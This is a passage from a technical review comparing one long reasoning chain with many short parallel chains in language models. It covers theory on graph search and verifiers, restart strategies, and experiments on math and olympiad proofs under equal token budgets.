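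Mirtaheri and colleagues apply it to "bridge graphs", strings of d junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of l edges and one of 2l. The algorithm can't tell the routes apart until it has followed one for l steps, so at each junction it has at best an even chance of getting through in l steps and otherwise needs at least 2l, which averages at least 1.5l. To finish in clearly fewer than 1.5ld steps, it would have to pick the shorter route at well over half the junctions, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as d grows. A simple search that sometimes also goes back the way it came needs about 2ld steps, and slightly more than that makes success almost certain.

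According to the paper's formulas, with 1,000 junctions, a chain of 2.2ld steps is right at least 99.3 per cent of the time. A chain of 1.35ld steps, about 60 per cent as long, is right at most 50.06 per cent of the time. If the short chains' errors are independent, it would take a majority vote of at least 150,000 short chains to get the right answer two times in three.

The result depends heavily on the simplified model. Mirtaheri and colleagues argue from earlier work that a transformer can look only a few steps ahead in a graph. That would make the model realistic, but they say it has no direct theoretical backing.

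The theorems also cover only threads that exchange nothing before the vote. A vote over short independent threads fails on connectivity, but parallel computers can solve it quickly by sharing results. In each round, one thread per pair of vertices checks whether some third vertex has a known link to both, and every thread then receives the new links. The distance covered doubles each round, so ten rounds are enough for a path of 1,000 edges. Connectivity is therefore a parallel problem by the definition in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*.

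### The graph experiments

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs. Some training chains gave only the shortest route to the target, while others recorded a whole search, including the dead ends. On graphs with five junctions, the model trained on full searches always found a valid route, and the model trained on shortest routes never did, because it couldn't predict which branch was the short one. It did about as well as a random walker, which would take the shortest route all the way with probability 1 in 768.

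On a smaller graph, the team sampled many short chains and kept any that reached a target. The success rate closely followed the probability that at least one of n independent random walks would reach it, so the number of short chains needed to match one long chain grew exponentially with the graph's depth.

They also tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, on 32 random versions of one graph, with up to 64 chains per version. Accuracy stayed near chance until chains reached about 1,000 tokens, many of which the models spent describing their general approach. Voting began to help only beyond that length. With 32 graphs and a standard deviation of up to eight points, this test can detect a large effect but can't measure its size precisely.

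The paper gives two slightly different accounts of what happens after that point. It reports that, for the small trained model, one longer chain always beat several shorter ones at the same total number of tokens. Its discussion concludes that once chains are long enough, adding threads becomes the more efficient way to improve. Both could be true, but for different models. The second fits the theory, because a chain long enough to finish the search gains little from extra length.

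*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar pattern in a task that requires a model to carry out steps correctly over many turns. The model Gemma 3 wrote a set of answers without reasoning, which together used as many tokens as its usual chain. A majority vote over these answers did only slightly better than a single one and far worse than the chain.

### Is mathematics inherently serial?

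*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proposes that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. It calls a problem parallel if circuits of reasonable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, and inherently serial otherwise. For an input of a million tokens, the base-two logarithm is about 20. Most theorists believe that some problems with efficient ordinary algorithms are inherently serial, but this too is unproven.

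The paper lists mathematical question answering as an inherently serial problem, but its argument concludes only that this is "likely". A school word problem is a network of quantities in which some values are needed to compute others. Evaluating a large network like this is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give fast parallel methods for every problem with an efficient algorithm. The paper argues that if school mathematics has this structure, olympiad problems probably do too, because the solver must also find the right approach.

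The argument is weak where it moves from school arithmetic to olympiad proofs. P-completeness describes how the hardest cases behave as they grow, but a word problem with six quantities is a small network, and the paper concedes that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice.

Proofs also allow more parallel work than Rule 110 because a mathematician can often state a lemma before proving it, whereas nobody knows the pattern of row 500 before computing it. One thread can assume the lemma and prove the theorem from it while another proves the lemma. The work has to be sequential only when the result of one step determines what the next should be, for example when a failed construction shows what condition a better one must meet.

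The paper also says that its hypothesis applies less directly to problems that no efficient algorithm can solve, where the total amount of computation matters more than its depth. Searching for a proof of limited length is probably such a problem, since a program can check a formal proof quickly but nobody knows a generally fast way to find one. Experimental results are mixed. The paper cites tests on competition problems in which one longer chain beat a majority vote, while *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that parallel sampling did better on AIME 2025.

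### When one success is enough

If each thread solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others, then all n threads fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each thread independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 threads give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 threads give 95 per cent. Adding threads does not increase the serial depth beyond that of a single thread.

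The formula also explains why the bridge graph is so hard for short chains. A proof that needs d correct choices in a row, each with an even chance, has p = 1/2^d. Ten choices need about 1,000 threads, and 30 need about a billion. A chain that can detect a wrong turn and go back needs only about two tries per choice. Adding threads is practical when p is one in a hundred, but not when p shrinks exponentially with the number of choices.

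Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all the problems fell much more slowly, in the pattern that *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had found for repeated sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a small share of problems with tiny values of p explains the difference.

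Suppose a single thread has a 0.1 chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 0.0001 chance of solving each problem in the other half. The best possible score is about 50.5 per cent with 100 threads and 54.8 per cent with 1,000, but 30,000 threads would solve nearly all the remaining problems. A plateau as threads are added is therefore weak evidence that the unsolved problems need longer reasoning.

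### What the verifier has to do

The formula gives the chance that a correct answer exists somewhere among the threads. To return it, the system must recognise it. If the verifier always accepts a correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, an accepted answer is correct with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of threads doesn't appear in this expression. With p = 0.01, the results are:

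| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent (no checking) | 1 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 91 per cent |
| None | 100 per cent |

With a verifier that passes one wrong answer in 20, the system will almost certainly accept an answer from 100 threads, and that answer will be wrong five times in six. Running 10,000 threads does not change that error rate. The verifier must pass wrong answers less often than the model finds proofs, so harder problems need better verifiers.

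According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most theoretical studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, which rarely exists in practice. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simple two-answer case, that a less noisy verifier makes best-of-n more likely to return the correct answer. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) tests the same method with verifiers of different strengths, including one that accepts everything and others built to reject about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of wrong programs.

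A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, provided that the formal statement matches the intended one. On the bridge graph with 1,000 junctions, a vote needed at least 150,000 of the shorter chains for a two-thirds chance of the right answer. If a checker can confirm that a chain has reached a target, about 1,800 chains could be enough for a 63 per cent chance. Those 1,800 chains still take about 1,100 times the work of the one long chain, and this factor grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

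### When to give up and start again

A single machine can also make its attempts one after another. Computer scientists studied this long before language models existed, in work on Las Vegas algorithms, which make random choices and take an unpredictable time but give only correct answers. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) describes an algorithm that finishes in one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Its average running time is infinite, but restarting it every second until it finishes reduces the average to 100 seconds.

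A less extreme case looks more like a long run on a mathematics problem. Suppose a run succeeds after one hour with probability 0.2 and otherwise needs 20 hours. Letting it run takes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.2 hours

on average. Stopping it after each hour and starting again takes 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 hours, because one attempt in five succeeds.

*Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) gives the general test. Restarting helps if, at some point, a run's expected remaining time is longer than the expected time of a fresh run. In the example, a run that has not succeeded after one hour has 19 hours left, while a fresh run takes 16.2 on average, so restarting is better. If the slow runs took five hours instead of 20, four hours would remain, compared with 4.2 for a fresh run, and waiting would be better. The two options are equal when the slow runs take six hours.

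In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved that if the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart after the same cutoff every time (*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts*, 2025). For an unknown distribution, they gave a fixed schedule of mostly short attempts with occasional longer ones. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) puts its expected time within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. That factor can make the schedule slower than letting one run finish, for example if every run takes the same time.

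Restarts help most when running times are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long runs are much more common than in an exponential distribution. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) notes that restarts can effectively remove these heavy tails, and programs that solve logic puzzles use restarts routinely. Restarts can also help without a heavy tail. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) derives a condition for when they help that also covers other distributions.

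Restarts can also run in parallel. In the example, five threads with a one-hour cutoff have a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds in the first hour. If the system repeats this until it succeeds, it takes on average about 1.5 hours instead of five and uses 7.4 thread-hours. Either way, the proof has a serial depth of only one hour.

Language models fit this theory only partly. A Las Vegas algorithm never stops with a wrong answer, but a model often does, so restarts need a verifier as much as parallel threads do. There is some evidence that wrong chains tend to be longer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems a small Nemotron model either finished within 2,000 tokens, with 88 per cent accuracy, or ran for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6 per cent accuracy. *Re²* (2026) attributes the extra length partly to attempts to fix a flawed beginning.

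Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, found that 89 per cent of 484 failed chains contained an early wrong commitment that the model never properly revised. Of these errors, 44 per cent came in the first fifth of the chain. Their method of restarting just before the error improved the average accuracy of the three smaller models but not of the largest, which had 120 billion parameters. All of this evidence comes from chains that ran for minutes rather than hours.

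A restart can keep part of the earlier chain. In *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, Atri and Luo (2026) kept the beginning of a stored chain and had the model rewrite the rest. Restarting near the end worked better than restarting at a random point. This seems to conflict with the finding about early errors because Chen and colleagues looked for errors only in failed chains, while Atri and Luo restarted chains of all kinds, many with a sound beginning worth keeping.

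### A proof made of dependent lemmas

The work a restart preserves can matter more than how often restarts happen. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and nobody can state a lemma until the one before it is proved. An attempt at one lemma takes an hour and succeeds half the time. A perfect verifier checks the result each hour, and a chain that gets a lemma wrong never recovers.

| Structure | Outcome | Work |
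|---|---|---|
| A million separate one-hour threads | Never succeeds | 1 million thread-hours |
| One ten-hour chain | Succeeds 1 time in 1,024 | 10 thread-hours |
| 1,024 separate ten-hour chains | 63 per cent chance after 10 hours | 10,240 thread-hours |
| One thread that restarts from the bare problem after each failure | 2,046 hours on average | 2,046 thread-hours |
| One thread that restarts from a summary of the proven lemmas | 20 hours on average | 20 thread-hours |
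| Five threads a round that share each proven lemma | 10.3 hours on average | 52 thread-hours |

Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, each depending on the one before, and each one-hour attempt at a lemma succeeds half the time. A million independent one-hour threads would prove the first lemma about half a million times and never reach the second. A single chain that restarts from the bare problem after each failure would take about 85 days on average, because each failure discards the lemmas already proved. If it instead resumes from a summary of those lemmas, each lemma takes two hours on average, and the whole proof takes less than a day. Five threads that share results would nearly halve that time, but no number of threads can bring it below ten hours, because the lemmas must be proved one after another.

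The summary does this well only because a lemma is easy to write down. If it recorded only that an approach had failed, the thread would be back to 2,046 hours. It may also be impossible to summarize well the feel for a problem that a chain builds up from many small failures. An unbroken chain keeps all of that in its context window, which is probably the best theoretical argument for very long chains in mathematics.

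A chain that could notice its own errors and try again would also need 20 hours on average, without any summaries. So a system that finds this proof after 20 hours could have used one unbroken chain or 20 short ones.

### What a higher score would show

A developer who wants to know whether serial depth helps has to change one thing at a time, and each kind of change supports a different conclusion.

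| Change, with everything else fixed | What a higher score shows about serial depth |
|---|---|
| More independent threads | Nothing; the threads sometimes succeed, and the system can often pick out a success |
| More restarts without memory | Nothing, even though the run lasts longer |
| Longer threads | Longer chains help, but the extra length may consist of separate attempts made one after another |
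| More restarts with summaries | Later chains build on earlier ones, if the same number of restarts without summaries does worse |
| More rounds with merging | Later rounds build on earlier ones, if the same threads without merging do worse |

A fair test of longer threads gives both systems the same total number of tokens, for example one chain of 800,000 against eight of 100,000. If the long chain wins, the reason may be that its later steps can build on earlier ones. But a poor verifier could produce the same result, because the eight-chain system needs a verifier to choose an answer and the single chain doesn't. To check, a developer can count how often at least one of the eight answers was correct, whether or not the system chose it. If that figure is much higher than the eight-chain system's score, the verifier is often failing to choose a correct answer. If it is still lower than the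 long chain's score, the extra length helps.

A clear win for summaries or merged rounds would show that dependent steps help when only a short text passes between them, but not that an unbroken chain does better still. To test that, the developer would have to compare them with an unbroken chain that uses the same number of tokens in one context window.

Most developers raise width, rounds and length together, because they want the best score. Doubling all three multiplies total work by eight and serial depth by four, and a single score before and after can't divide the gain between them. The division may not even exist. In the example of the ten lemmas, with the threads sharing each lemma as soon as one of them has proved it, the chance of a complete proof is:

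| | 5 one-hour rounds | 10 one-hour rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thread | 0 | 0.1 per cent |
| 5 threads | 0 | 73 per cent |

Extra threads alone don't help and extra rounds alone barely help, but the two together solve the problem nearly three times in four. Someone who saw only the first and last of these four results could wrongly credit the whole gain to either longer reasoning or parallel threads. OpenAI said it had increased both thinking time and parallel compute for its 2025 olympiad system, but it has not published a result with only one of them increased.

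## Experiments comparing one long chain with many short ones at equal cost

Several teams have compared one long chain with several short ones, using the same total number of tokens for each approach. Most of these experiments tested small models on short-answer problems, with no more tokens than a current model could write in a few minutes. Some results favor one long chain and others favor several short ones. In an October 2026 experiment, four frontier models could use up to 1.6 million tokens for each olympiad proof.

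### A small model trained to write chains of a set length

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write chains of a requested length. Each training problem came with an instruction to think for a number of tokens picked at random between 100 and 4,000. The model earned one point for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 points for each token above or below the target, so a response 1,000 tokens too long or too short lost 0.3 points. In a second version of the model, the requested number was a maximum.

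Aggarwal and Welleck requested chains of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens, and accuracy on contest problems rose with the requested length. They then compared the longer chains with majority votes over several shorter ones that used about the same total number of tokens, such as seven chains of 512 against one of 3,600. Voting almost always did worse than the longer chain, although in some cases it improved on a single chain by more than 10 per cent. They ran the voting comparison with only one random seed, and say that a small dip at the last point is not statistically significant.

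One example in the paper asks for the largest real part of an expression in complex numbers. With 512 tokens, the model added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave 625.6 instead of 540. With 3,600 tokens, it added correctly and checked the square root. A vote among short chains could also have fixed this error if most of the others had added correctly, so the example doesn't explain why the long chains did better overall. But words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in the longer outputs.

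Some of the short chains may have been too short to finish the problem. The model that Aggarwal and Welleck started from had learned to reason in a context of 24,000 tokens, so even their longest chains were short for it. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in small models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. With eight chains per question, doubling the limit on each chain from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens added 3.7 percentage points to accuracy, while doubling the number of chains to 16 added only 0.15. Many chains had reasoned validly but reached the limit before they wrote down the letter of their answer. The extra tokens helped those chains finish, which doesn't show that longer chains reason more deeply.

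### The shortest and longest of 20 chains

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025). They had four open models answer each question 20 times, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and compared the shortest finished chain, the longest and one picked at random. The mathematics questions came from three contests with 30 problems each. The table gives average accuracy, with average chain length in brackets.

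| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super, 49 billion parameters | 63.4% (7,083 tokens) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670 billion | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

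The longest chain was the least accurate for every model on every contest. The shortest chain was more accurate than a randomly chosen one in nine of the 12 combinations of model and contest. In the other three, the difference was small except for QwQ on AIME 2025.

Hassid and colleagues developed a method that starts several chains at once, stops them all when the first few finish, and takes a vote among their answers. Voting among the first three chains to finish beat an ordinary majority vote at every total budget they tested. For DeepSeek-R1 with 100,000 tokens per question, the gain was about 4 per cent. Both methods use parallel chains, so the result shows how to choose among short attempts but does not compare them with one long chain on the same budget. Finding the shortest of 20 R1-Distill chains, by running them all until the first one finishes, takes about 116,000 tokens, ten times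 as many as one ordinary chain.

### Long because of the budget or long because of trouble

In the L1 experiment, the researchers set the length of the chain, whereas in the experiment by Hassid and colleagues, the length depended on how each attempt went. The longer chains had more often taken a wrong approach and then tried to recover, and the difference in length was not due to difficulty, since all 20 chains were attempts at the same question. Because a chain can be long when the model is struggling, the poor accuracy of long chains is weak evidence of what would happen if every chain had a larger budget.

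The contents of the chains support this explanation. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. On the mathematics problems, the R1-Distill model's incorrect chains averaged 352 of these words, compared with 95 in its correct chains. When the team compared chains of similar length, the correct ones still had fewer in most cases, though DeepSeek-R1 was an exception on mathematics.

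Harder questions still needed more reasoning. The R1-Distill model's correct answers averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the questions and 14,400 on the hardest third. Stopping every answer at 5,000 tokens would save time on the easy questions but lose most of the correct answers on the hard ones.

A simple example shows how both findings can hold for the same model. Suppose that, on a particular question, the model finds a good approach early in 60 per cent of attempts, finishes these in 5,000 tokens, and gets 90 per cent of them right. The other attempts take 20,000 tokens, and it gets 30 per cent of them right. Its long chains are then far less accurate than its short ones. But the model is right 66 per cent of the time overall, and a limit of 5,000 tokens would reduce that to 54 per cent because the longer attempts would never finish.

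Two short chains can still be more accurate than one long chain while using fewer tokens on average. An unlimited chain in this example uses 11,000 tokens on average. Two chains capped at 5,000 tokens each use at most 10,000, and there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one finishes. Taking whichever finishes gives a correct answer about 76 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for the single chain. The example assumes that a wandering chain recovers and ends up right 30 per cent of the time. If it did so more than 54 per cent of the time, the single long chain would be more accurate.

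A larger budget can also worsen results on easy problems. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two models to work at three levels of effort, using solutions to the same problems that averaged about 1,500, 2,500 and 3,700 tokens. The lowest level gave the best results on school arithmetic, while the higher two did better on harder questions. The longer training solutions also contained more rounds of reasoning with mistakes.

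### Pushing a finished model to continue

Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model to write chains of the lengths they tested. Other teams made models continue after they had already reached an answer, and in most of those tests the parallel chains did better than the single long one.

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) prompted QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter R1 model to revise their own answers for 40 steps, and compared this with sampling ten independent solutions. For the same number of tokens, the independent solutions raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, by much more. Any correct revision counted towards coverage, so abandoning right answers cannot explain the revising chain's smaller gain. Revision also took more computation for the same number of tokens, because the model had to attend to an ever longer text.

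*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave each problem 16,000 tokens. Parallel chains were about 22 per cent more accurate than a single chain that the researchers pushed to continue when it was about to stop, and about 47 per cent more accurate than one they held to an exact length. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) found a bigger gap with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model solved nine problems at the start, 16 with 32 parallel samples, and nine when it spent the same budget on sequential reasoning.

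The paper's explanation is that errors carry over from one revision to the next, while independent samples can explore different solutions. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) cite similar evidence in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*. Their source, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, attributes part of the disadvantage of sequential sampling to reduced exploration.

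Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion in a larger comparison with five open models and three sets of reasoning problems. At equal token budgets, chains that built on earlier attempts beat a vote over parallel chains in 95.6 per cent of configurations, with gains in accuracy of up to 46.7 per cent. They improved the sequential method further with a weighted vote that gave an answer more weight when the model was more certain of the words in its reasoning. Such a vote can keep a right answer even if a later revision replaces it, whereas the accuracy comparison in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* used only the last revision. This might explain some of the difference in accuracy, but not the difference in coverage.

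The outcome of these comparisons depends a lot on how the experimenter lengthens the chain. If a model prompted to revise its work 40 times does worse than many short attempts, that doesn't show that a model trained to reason for hours would too.

### Olympiad proofs with 1.6 million tokens

Hasan and colleagues tested frontier models on proofs at a scale closer to an hours-long run. They used 57 non-geometry problems: 35 from olympiads and selection tests held in 2026, and 22 from a collection of hard proof problems published by Google. The models were Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each run had 1.6 million output tokens, split equally among one, two, four or eight independent attempts. At 50 tokens a second, a single attempt would take almost nine hours, while eight attempts in parallel would take 67 minutes.

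In each attempt, the model alternated between criticising and revising its proof in one continuous session. The software automatically compacted the session into a summary at 900,000 tokens, so an attempt that used the full 1.6 million was compacted at least once. An attempt could end early, after at least ten rounds, if the model found no gap in two self-criticisms in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs. In a sample of 50, it agreed with a panel of olympiad medallists on 48 about whether the proof counted as a solution.

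Each model had three runs on each of the 57 problems, or 171 runs, for each way of dividing the tokens. Muse solved 77 of the 171 with two attempts of 800,000 tokens and 93 with four attempts of 400,000. Something other than depth may explain part of this gap, because Muse's success rate in the first 200,000 tokens differed enough between four attempts and eight to make a forecast wrong by about 16 solved runs.

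The team also compared giving an unfinished attempt another 200,000 tokens with using them on a fresh start. The table averages the results over seven points in the run. The team estimated the outcomes of the fresh starts from other runs rather than launching new ones.

| Model | Better use of the next 200,000 tokens | Extra runs solved, out of 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Fresh attempt | 9.2 |
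| GPT-5.5 | Fresh attempt | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Continue | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Continue | 0.5 |

Only Muse did much better with fresh attempts than with one long one. In 38 of its 171 single long attempts, it stopped because it found nothing wrong when criticizing its own work, although it had never produced a correct proof. This happened 22 times with GPT-5.4, four times with Opus and never with GPT-5.5. Stopping early leaves the rest of the budget unused, while a fresh attempt has a new chance of finding a proof. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 also did it fairly often and still gained slightly from continuing.

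### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Hasan and colleagues explain the differences between models by splitting a proof into two stages. The model first has to find a strategy that can work (discovery) and then has to turn it into a complete proof (execution). Suppose it finds a strategy in each block of 200,000 tokens with probability α, and then completes the proof within j blocks with probability ε(j), counting the block in which it found the strategy. A strategy found in block k of a K-block attempt leaves K − k + 1 blocks for execution, so the chance of a proof is the sum, over k from 1 to K, of

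α × (1 − α)^(k − 1) × ε(K − k + 1)

The best way to divide a budget depends on how ε grows. The table uses a budget of eight blocks and an illustrative 5 per cent chance of finding a strategy in each block.

| Chance of completing the proof after finding a strategy | One attempt of eight blocks | Eight attempts of one block |
|---|---|---|
| Certain within the same block | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| 50% within the same block, certain with one more | 31.9% | 18.3% |
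| 50%, however long the attempt continues | 16.8% | 18.3% |

If execution is quick and certain, it makes no difference how the tokens are divided among attempts. If execution takes time, short attempts often find the right idea and then run out of tokens. If the model either completes a proof quickly or never does, a fresh attempt is better than continuing. Hasan and colleagues also prove that one long attempt is best when good strategies are extremely rare and execution improves with time, because splitting the tokens leaves the model less time to use the idea without giving it more chances to find it.

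To measure execution, the team gave each model a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within 200,000 tokens and 168 within 1.6 million, so it is close to the first row of the table. Opus completed 113 within 200,000 tokens and 153 within 1.6 million, so it had much more to gain from longer attempts. Forecasts of Opus's results for a single long attempt had a typical error of 2.9 solved runs when they included this measurement, compared with 7.2 when they used only its success in short attempts. For GPT-5.5, the forecast based only on short attempts was slightly more accurate.

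In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a vote among many short chains did much worse than one long chain on a task that requires little beyond carrying out given steps. The paper contrasts this result with mathematics, where other researchers have found parallel sampling highly competitive. By the same logic, a vote should do best on problems whose solutions are hard to find but short to write out.

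The model's main weakness is that it assumes a new idea is as likely late in an attempt as at the beginning. Muse's results fit better if discovery becomes less likely as the attempt goes on, as one would expect of a chain stuck on a wrong approach. The experiment counted a run as solved if any of its attempts produced a correct proof, so these figures are the best case for parallel attempts. The scoring is similarly favorable to the single attempt, which counts as solved if any of its checkpoints contained a correct proof.

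Formal proof checkers largely solve the problem of choosing among attempts. *OProver* (2026) tested models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on five sets of formal problems, dividing a fixed budget between rounds of refinement and independent samples in each round. The best division depended on how likely a single chain was to succeed. On the hardest set, eight rounds worked best, and beyond that, more refinement no longer made up for having fewer samples.

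### Which findings carry over to hours-long runs

Most of the 2025 experiments combined short chains by majority vote, which doesn't work for proofs and can discard correct answers. If three of eight chains find the right number and the other five agree on a wrong one, the vote selects the wrong number, whereas a reliable verifier would select the right one. Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkBooster*, compared ways of choosing among attempts and got their best results in mathematics with a separate model trained to score reasoning steps. Aggarwal and Welleck's result is therefore stronger evidence against voting over short chains than against using short chains with a good verifier.

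Whether one long chain or many short ones works better may depend on the model. Hasan and colleagues tested four frontier models with the same problems, software and budget, and two did better by continuing while two did better by starting again. Results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model from early 2025 are a poor guide to any of them. The reasons a method succeeds or fails probably carry over to other models better than the rankings do. For example, voting doesn't help if every chain is too short to finish, and a chain that has settled on a wrong approach may be worth abandoning at any length.

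At a much larger scale, a few medium-length sessions can beat both one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave coding agents 100 million tokens for a problem of packing shapes together. Three sessions of about 33 million tokens scored 264 Elo points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones. On the chess scale, these gaps mean the three sessions would win about 82 and 89 per cent of the time. Each packing has a measurable score, so the best of several is easy to identify. The study also found that after the first few compactions, an agent improved no faster than independent attempts would, and often more slowly.

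A test with a small budget can also rank methods in the wrong order. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on software tasks with budgets of up to a billion tokens. On four of the tasks, their system trailed the best competitor at 175 million tokens but led at 700 million. In another test, larger groups of parallel workers were 337 processor cycles behind the smallest group at a quarter of the budget, but within four cycles of it at the full budget. The agents could run and time these programs, so the results may not apply to proofs.

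Some comparisons hold waiting time equal instead of tokens. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that choosing among many parallel answers written without a long chain of thought could beat longer reasoning with a similar delay. This is useful to someone who needs an answer soon and has spare machines, but it doesn't show that short attempts use tokens more efficiently.

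It can be hard to ensure that commercial models use equal numbers of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same thinking budget as a single agent and as several agents working in sequence. With a budget of 100 tokens, the group scored 46.2 per cent and the single agent 33.3 per cent, but the group also wrote almost four times as many visible words. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 54.7 to 51.6 per cent, although its reported use was only about 1,270 tokens. The study considers the token counts reported by Google's service unreliable, so it compares systems by the budget requested. Hasan and colleagues relied on counts from the companies that run the models, so their 1.6 million tokens may not represent exactly the same amount of reasoning for each model.

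## Experiments with summaries, restarts and threads that share results

The equal-compute experiments compared one long chain with attempts that shared no results. Most published systems fall between the two, either cutting a chain and carrying part of it forward or running several threads and merging their findings. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mostly on small open models whose full reasoning they can read. Cutting a chain leaves its total work and nominal serial depth roughly unchanged, so the cutting experiments test whether later steps need to see all the earlier ones. Merging adds a little serial depth to a run of many parallel threads, so the merging experiments test whether a stage that builds on earlier results helps more than extra attempts.

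### Quality that falls as the context fills

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, isolated the effect of length by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 64 separate multiplications, each a three-digit number times a two-digit number, to solve in order within 49,152 tokens. No multiplication depends on another, so a model that worked equally well throughout would be as accurate at the end of the list as at the start. When the model worked in one unbroken chain, its accuracy fell steadily, to below 5 per cent on the last problems.

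They then cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and had the model continue from the question and at most 256 tokens of other text.

| Text carried over each cut | Correct answers, all 64 problems |
|---|---|
| No cuts: one unbroken chain | 46.9% |
| First 100 tokens of the run and the last 156 before the cut | 70.7% |
| Summary by an untrained summariser, and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
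| Summary by a trained summariser, and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| Exact statement, written by a rule, of which problems are done | 87.5% |

Even the crudest way of cutting the chain added 24 points. Problems the model never reached were scored as wrong, so part of the unbroken chain's loss may come from stalling rather than from arithmetic errors. The model is also an extreme case, because Cao and Xie chose models with a short effective context to leave room for improvement. Current flagship models probably decline much later, though we can't tell from this experiment how much later.

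In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) speculate about one possible cause. Developers first train most language models on short stretches of text, around 8,000 tokens, so the models may think more sharply within that length.

### Replacing the reasoning with a summary

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *InftyThink*, trained models to stop and summarise as they work:

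1. The model reads the problem and reasons for up to 4,000 tokens.
2. It writes a short summary of its progress, and the software drops the reasoning.
3. The model reads the problem and the summary, reasons for up to 4,000 more tokens, and writes a new summary that replaces the old one.
4. The cycle repeats until the model writes a conclusion instead of a summary, or until it has gone round ten times.

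The training data came from 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Software cut each solution into pieces at sentence or paragraph breaks, and another model, Llama 3.3 70B, summarised the progress up to each cut. This produced 333,000 training examples. The baseline was the same models trained on the uncut solutions. The table gives average accuracy and length over three test sets: MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions).

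| Model | Unbroken chain | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 74.8% (5,990 tokens) | 78.9% (6,750) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.5% (7,270) | 70.8% (7,970) |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 82.1% (5,330) | 82.2% (5,550) |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 85.7% (4,140) | 86.9% (4,990) |

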